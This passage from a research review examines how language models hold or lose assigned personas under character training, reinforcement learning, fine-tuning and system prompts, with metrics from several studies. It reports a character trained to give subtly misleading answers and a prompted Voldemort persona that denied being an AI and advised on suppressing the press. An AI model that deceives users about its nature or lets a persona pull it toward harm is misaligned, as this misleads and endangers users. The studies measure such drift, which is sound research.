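A second test used no such instruction. The original chat model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model then answered the request "Tell me more." After distillation alone, the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the full training, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The models usually returned to the trained character despite the earlier assistant-like reply, as would be expected if their default had shifted from the assistant to that character.

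The classifier had to pick one of the 11 characters and could not answer "ordinary assistant", so a trace of sarcasm might have been enough for a correct guess. The test also ended after one follow-up. The third stage added more training as well as a different kind of data, so the improvement it brought is partly evidence that the amount of training matters. The two effects can't be separated without a control group that received the same amount of extra distillation. More training toward any character may well make the model keep to it more firmly.

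Character training mostly had little effect on the models' general ability, as measured by five standard tests. The exception was the harmful character, whose constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. A judge found the trained model's replies more coherent than the prompted model's in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

But the researchers trained one character into each copy and did not ask the sarcastic copy to play Gaston. The robustness they measured might make it harder for that copy to do so. A model that keeps returning to sarcasm is no better for a user who wants Gaston than one that keeps returning to politeness.

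Training can also change the assistant without using any of its own replies. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories in which pairs of characters behave in opposite ways. Afterwards, the assistant behaved more like whichever character resembled it more, even in the first turn of a conversation. The same selective effect appeared in personas set by a system prompt and in personas that base models picked up from a few examples. If resemblance determines which behaviors carry over, training a polite character could affect a polite custom persona more than it affects a boastful one. The experiments tracked particular behaviors set off by a trigger, so they don't show how long any persona would last.

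### Rewarding a match with the description

Character training gives a model one new default. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a model for matching whatever description it had received. They wanted language models to simulate a human chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist. A model playing a depressed patient often seems cured after a few turns. The researchers suspect that RLHF contributes to this because it favors cheerful, helpful replies.

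They measured consistency in three ways. Let P be the persona description, r₁ to r_T be the speaker's lines, and J(x, y) be 1 if a judge model finds y consistent with x and 0 otherwise.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that fit the description: (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t).
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, from the second on, that contradict no earlier line: (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), where the minimum runs over all earlier lines i.
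- **Q&A consistency** uses a set of questions about the persona. After each turn, the judge infers the answers from the conversation so far, and the score is the share that agree with the answers in the description.

Suppose a patient with severe social anxiety speaks ten lines and starts to enjoy parties at the seventh. Prompt-to-line consistency is 0.6 and line-to-line consistency is 5/9, or about 0.56. A patient who enjoyed parties from the first line would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. The patients played by Gemma 2 2B partly resembled this second case, with average scores of 0.67 and 0.98.

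Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also used for RLHF. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. If the untrained model's scores were the same as in an earlier test (0.62, 0.82 and 0.66), the trained model's scores were about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. PPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning and another preference method. They report that consistency stayed high as dialogues grew from 10 to 60 turns.

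PPO can strengthen a patient persona as well as the assistant persona, depending on the reward. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that more intense post-training always makes a model more likely to return to its assistant persona. However, the same measure served as both the training reward and the main test, which favors PPO over the alternatives. Human raters who scored ten dialogues also found that consistency had improved.

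The evaluation used ten existing personas, all within roles that the training had covered, so it did not test whether a model that learned to remain an anxious patient could also remain a vampire. It also lacked a no-persona baseline, so the score can't distinguish a patient who cheers up because the model is reverting to the assistant from one who is only responding to an encouraging therapist.

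### Speakers in simulated meetings

Models can also be trained to take on the personas of real people. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) transcribed public Zoom recordings of an appeals court in Washington, DC, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, naming the speaker of each line. They fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on these transcripts and had them simulate whole meetings. For comparison, they had the same models simulate meetings without fine-tuning, using only a detailed system prompt that included a profile and sample lines for each speaker.

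A classifier guessed who was speaking in the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting, and drift was its late accuracy minus its early accuracy. (The appendix labels the figures as early minus late, but its interpretation requires the reverse.) Fine-tuning cut the average drift, ignoring sign, from 0.128 to 0.080. It lowered drift in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered three models, three settings, and transcripts with and without tags for the purpose of each line.

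Much of the difference came from the court hearings, the smallest dataset. There, the accuracy of the prompted GPT-OSS model fell by 0.38 without tags and 0.45 with them, while the fine-tuned versions changed by −0.03 and +0.13. Llama was almost stable with a prompt alone, and fine-tuning did not improve it on average. Many fine-tuned models had positive drift, meaning their speakers became easier to recognize as the meeting went on. An average that ignores the sign counts this as instability, so it may understate the benefit of fine-tuning.

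Even after fine-tuning, the classifier picked the intended speaker for only 20% to 33% of lines on average, so stable drift around that level is a modest achievement.

The test bears on why prompted personas fade. Merrill and Srivastava cut the visible history to 1,024 tokens, so the amount of text competing with the system prompt stopped growing after the opening minutes. Speakers in the prompted court hearings still became less recognizable. The growing length of the conversation can't easily explain that. The model could have been copying its own increasingly generic lines, or the later agenda items might have invited more generic speech. But no model had more than a short stretch of the meeting in view at once, so the result is weak evidence about conversations that stay in view for a hundred rounds.

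Fine-tuning taught the models something about each speaker, but they still depended a good deal on the description in the system prompt. With tags and the full system prompt, a second set of classifiers labeled 64% of the fine-tuned models' lines as typical of the intended speaker. Without any system prompt, this fell to 34%, compared with 9% for models with neither a system prompt nor fine-tuning. The speakers came from the training transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could play a newly elected board member from a profile.

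### When a system prompt goes as deep

In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues found a case where a prompted character was deeper than a trained one, which suggests that training is not the only way to make a character stick. They scored the Voldemort personas mentioned earlier, all played by GPT-4.1, on depth and value drift. Depth combines measures such as whether the model names itself as the character, denies being an AI and stays in character when told to step out. Value drift is how far the persona moves the model's behavior toward harm.

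| How GPT-4.1 took on the persona | Depth (0 to 1) | Value drift (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Four rewordings of the system prompt gave depths between 0.85 and 0.96, and using a second judge model changed each depth score by at most 0.01. The shortest wording, which gave only the name, reached a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of just 0.18. The instruction to answer in character was apparently responsible for much of the effect of Voldemort's values on the answers. With a Stalin persona, the system prompt had the same advantage on the measures of identity.

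A commenter on the post doubted the result, citing the large gap between prompting and training that Maiya and colleagues had found under adversarial prompts. The commenter asked whether the results differed because a 70-billion-parameter model follows a system prompt much better than an 8-billion-parameter one. The Llama results fit this suggestion, since the prompted 8B model was brittle in one study and the prompted 70B model reached a depth of 0.96 in the other.

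The studies also differ in their training methods and characters. Berczi and colleagues used narrow fine-tuning, without the preference pairs and 12,000 introspective texts of full character training. Their result therefore shows that a good prompt can beat a limited fine-tune, which is less surprising than beating the best available one. A model playing Voldemort also has a famous identity to maintain, while one playing "a sarcastic assistant" can drop the sarcasm and still be an assistant. Fine-tuned versions existed only for GPT-4.1 and two personas, so nobody has yet compared a strong prompt with full character training on the same large model.

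How deeply a model takes on a persona is also different from how long the persona lasts. Most of the test items are brief exchanges, and the longest runs for nine turns. In one example, the prompted Voldemort refused a dangerous chemistry request at turn 3 but gave advice on suppressing the press at turn 9. That looks like movement further into the character, the opposite of reversion, but the two requests were different and the second may have been easier to grant.

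Prompted personas can last longer in some settings. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models with explicit persona descriptions played characters through complete simulated stories. Their average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median trend was flat. Without a description, a model at first inferred the character from the story, then matched it less well as the transcript grew. The study excluded characters that failed a check for the persona's presence, up to about a third of them for one model. If the trend also left out these characters, the personas would look steadier than they were. The simulated story may also keep reinforcing the role, as an interview does.

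Not every model accepted a prompted persona. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35 as Voldemort. It rarely refused the identity questions outright, but it mostly kept its assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses other personas, but they didn't test this, and the models differ in many other ways. If they are right, training one character deeply makes others harder to adopt, an effect *Open Character Training* did not measure.

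### Training on thousands of characters

To hold any persona on request, a model needs a different kind of training, in which the right voice depends on the persona description. Several projects from 2026 attempt this and test the model on characters it hasn't seen. *PersonaArena* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,228 examples from the 50 highest-scoring role-play dialogues. In scenarios with unseen personas, the model's scores rose by about 22% on average, and DPO added another 5%.

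In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale and also tested long dialogues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly on a collection of 17,966 characters from 771 books, using the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives a character summary of about 100 tokens and generates its own replies in dialogues of up to 40 turns. The teacher, a slowly updated copy, receives a full profile of about 2,000 tokens and assigns probabilities to each token of the student's reply. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Where the teacher gives one token most of the probability, as in a catchphrase, the student learns to copy it closely. Elsewhere, the training objective leaves more room for variety.

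The table compares this method with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with the researchers' own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' multi-turn reinforcement learning. Every model received only the short summary during testing.

| Method | Consistency at 10 turns (0 to 100) | At 60 turns | Unseen characters, familiar genre (1 to 5) | Unseen characters, new genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
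| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 3.25 | 3.10 |
| Self-distillation | 88.2 | 83.0 | 3.44 | 3.32 |

Supervised fine-tuning on a huge variety of characters did not prevent a drop of 22 points, which counts against the simplest view of the role of data, that varied voices are enough. All three methods used the same training data, so the difference in their results must come from how the model learned from it. Self-distillation trains the model on its own long dialogues, including its smaller lapses, which fits the idea that self-reinforcing mistakes cause much of the decline. However, supervised fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because its training dialogues came with full profiles and the test did not. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning slowed the decline or made it worse.

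Self-distillation scored 0.08 lower on unseen characters in familiar genres than on known ones. Xu and colleagues call this the smallest drop of any method, although supervised fine-tuning dropped by the same amount. Reinforcement learning dropped by 0.15 in familiar genres and 0.29 in new ones, which suggests that more of what it learned was specific to the training characters. These methods can teach a model to use the description in its prompt, as did the recognition training that made Dierking and colleagues' models steerable again, and the skill partly carries over to new descriptions.

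The two halves of the table are not fully comparable, because the scores for unseen characters are averages on a standard benchmark rather than measurements over 60 turns. Each score also comes from a single training run. The training dialogues mixed natural conversation with questions about the character, but did not include the plain requests that weakened personas fastest in the hundred-round tests.

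Role-play training is now used in released models as well as research models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its released models, describes long role-play as a separate part of post-training, with its own data and its own reward based on user feedback. The accompanying benchmark penalizes breaks in character. A longer post-training run for such a model may include more practice at staying in character as well as at being the assistant. Comparing released models by amount of post-training alone could therefore show less reversion to the assistant persona in the model with more.
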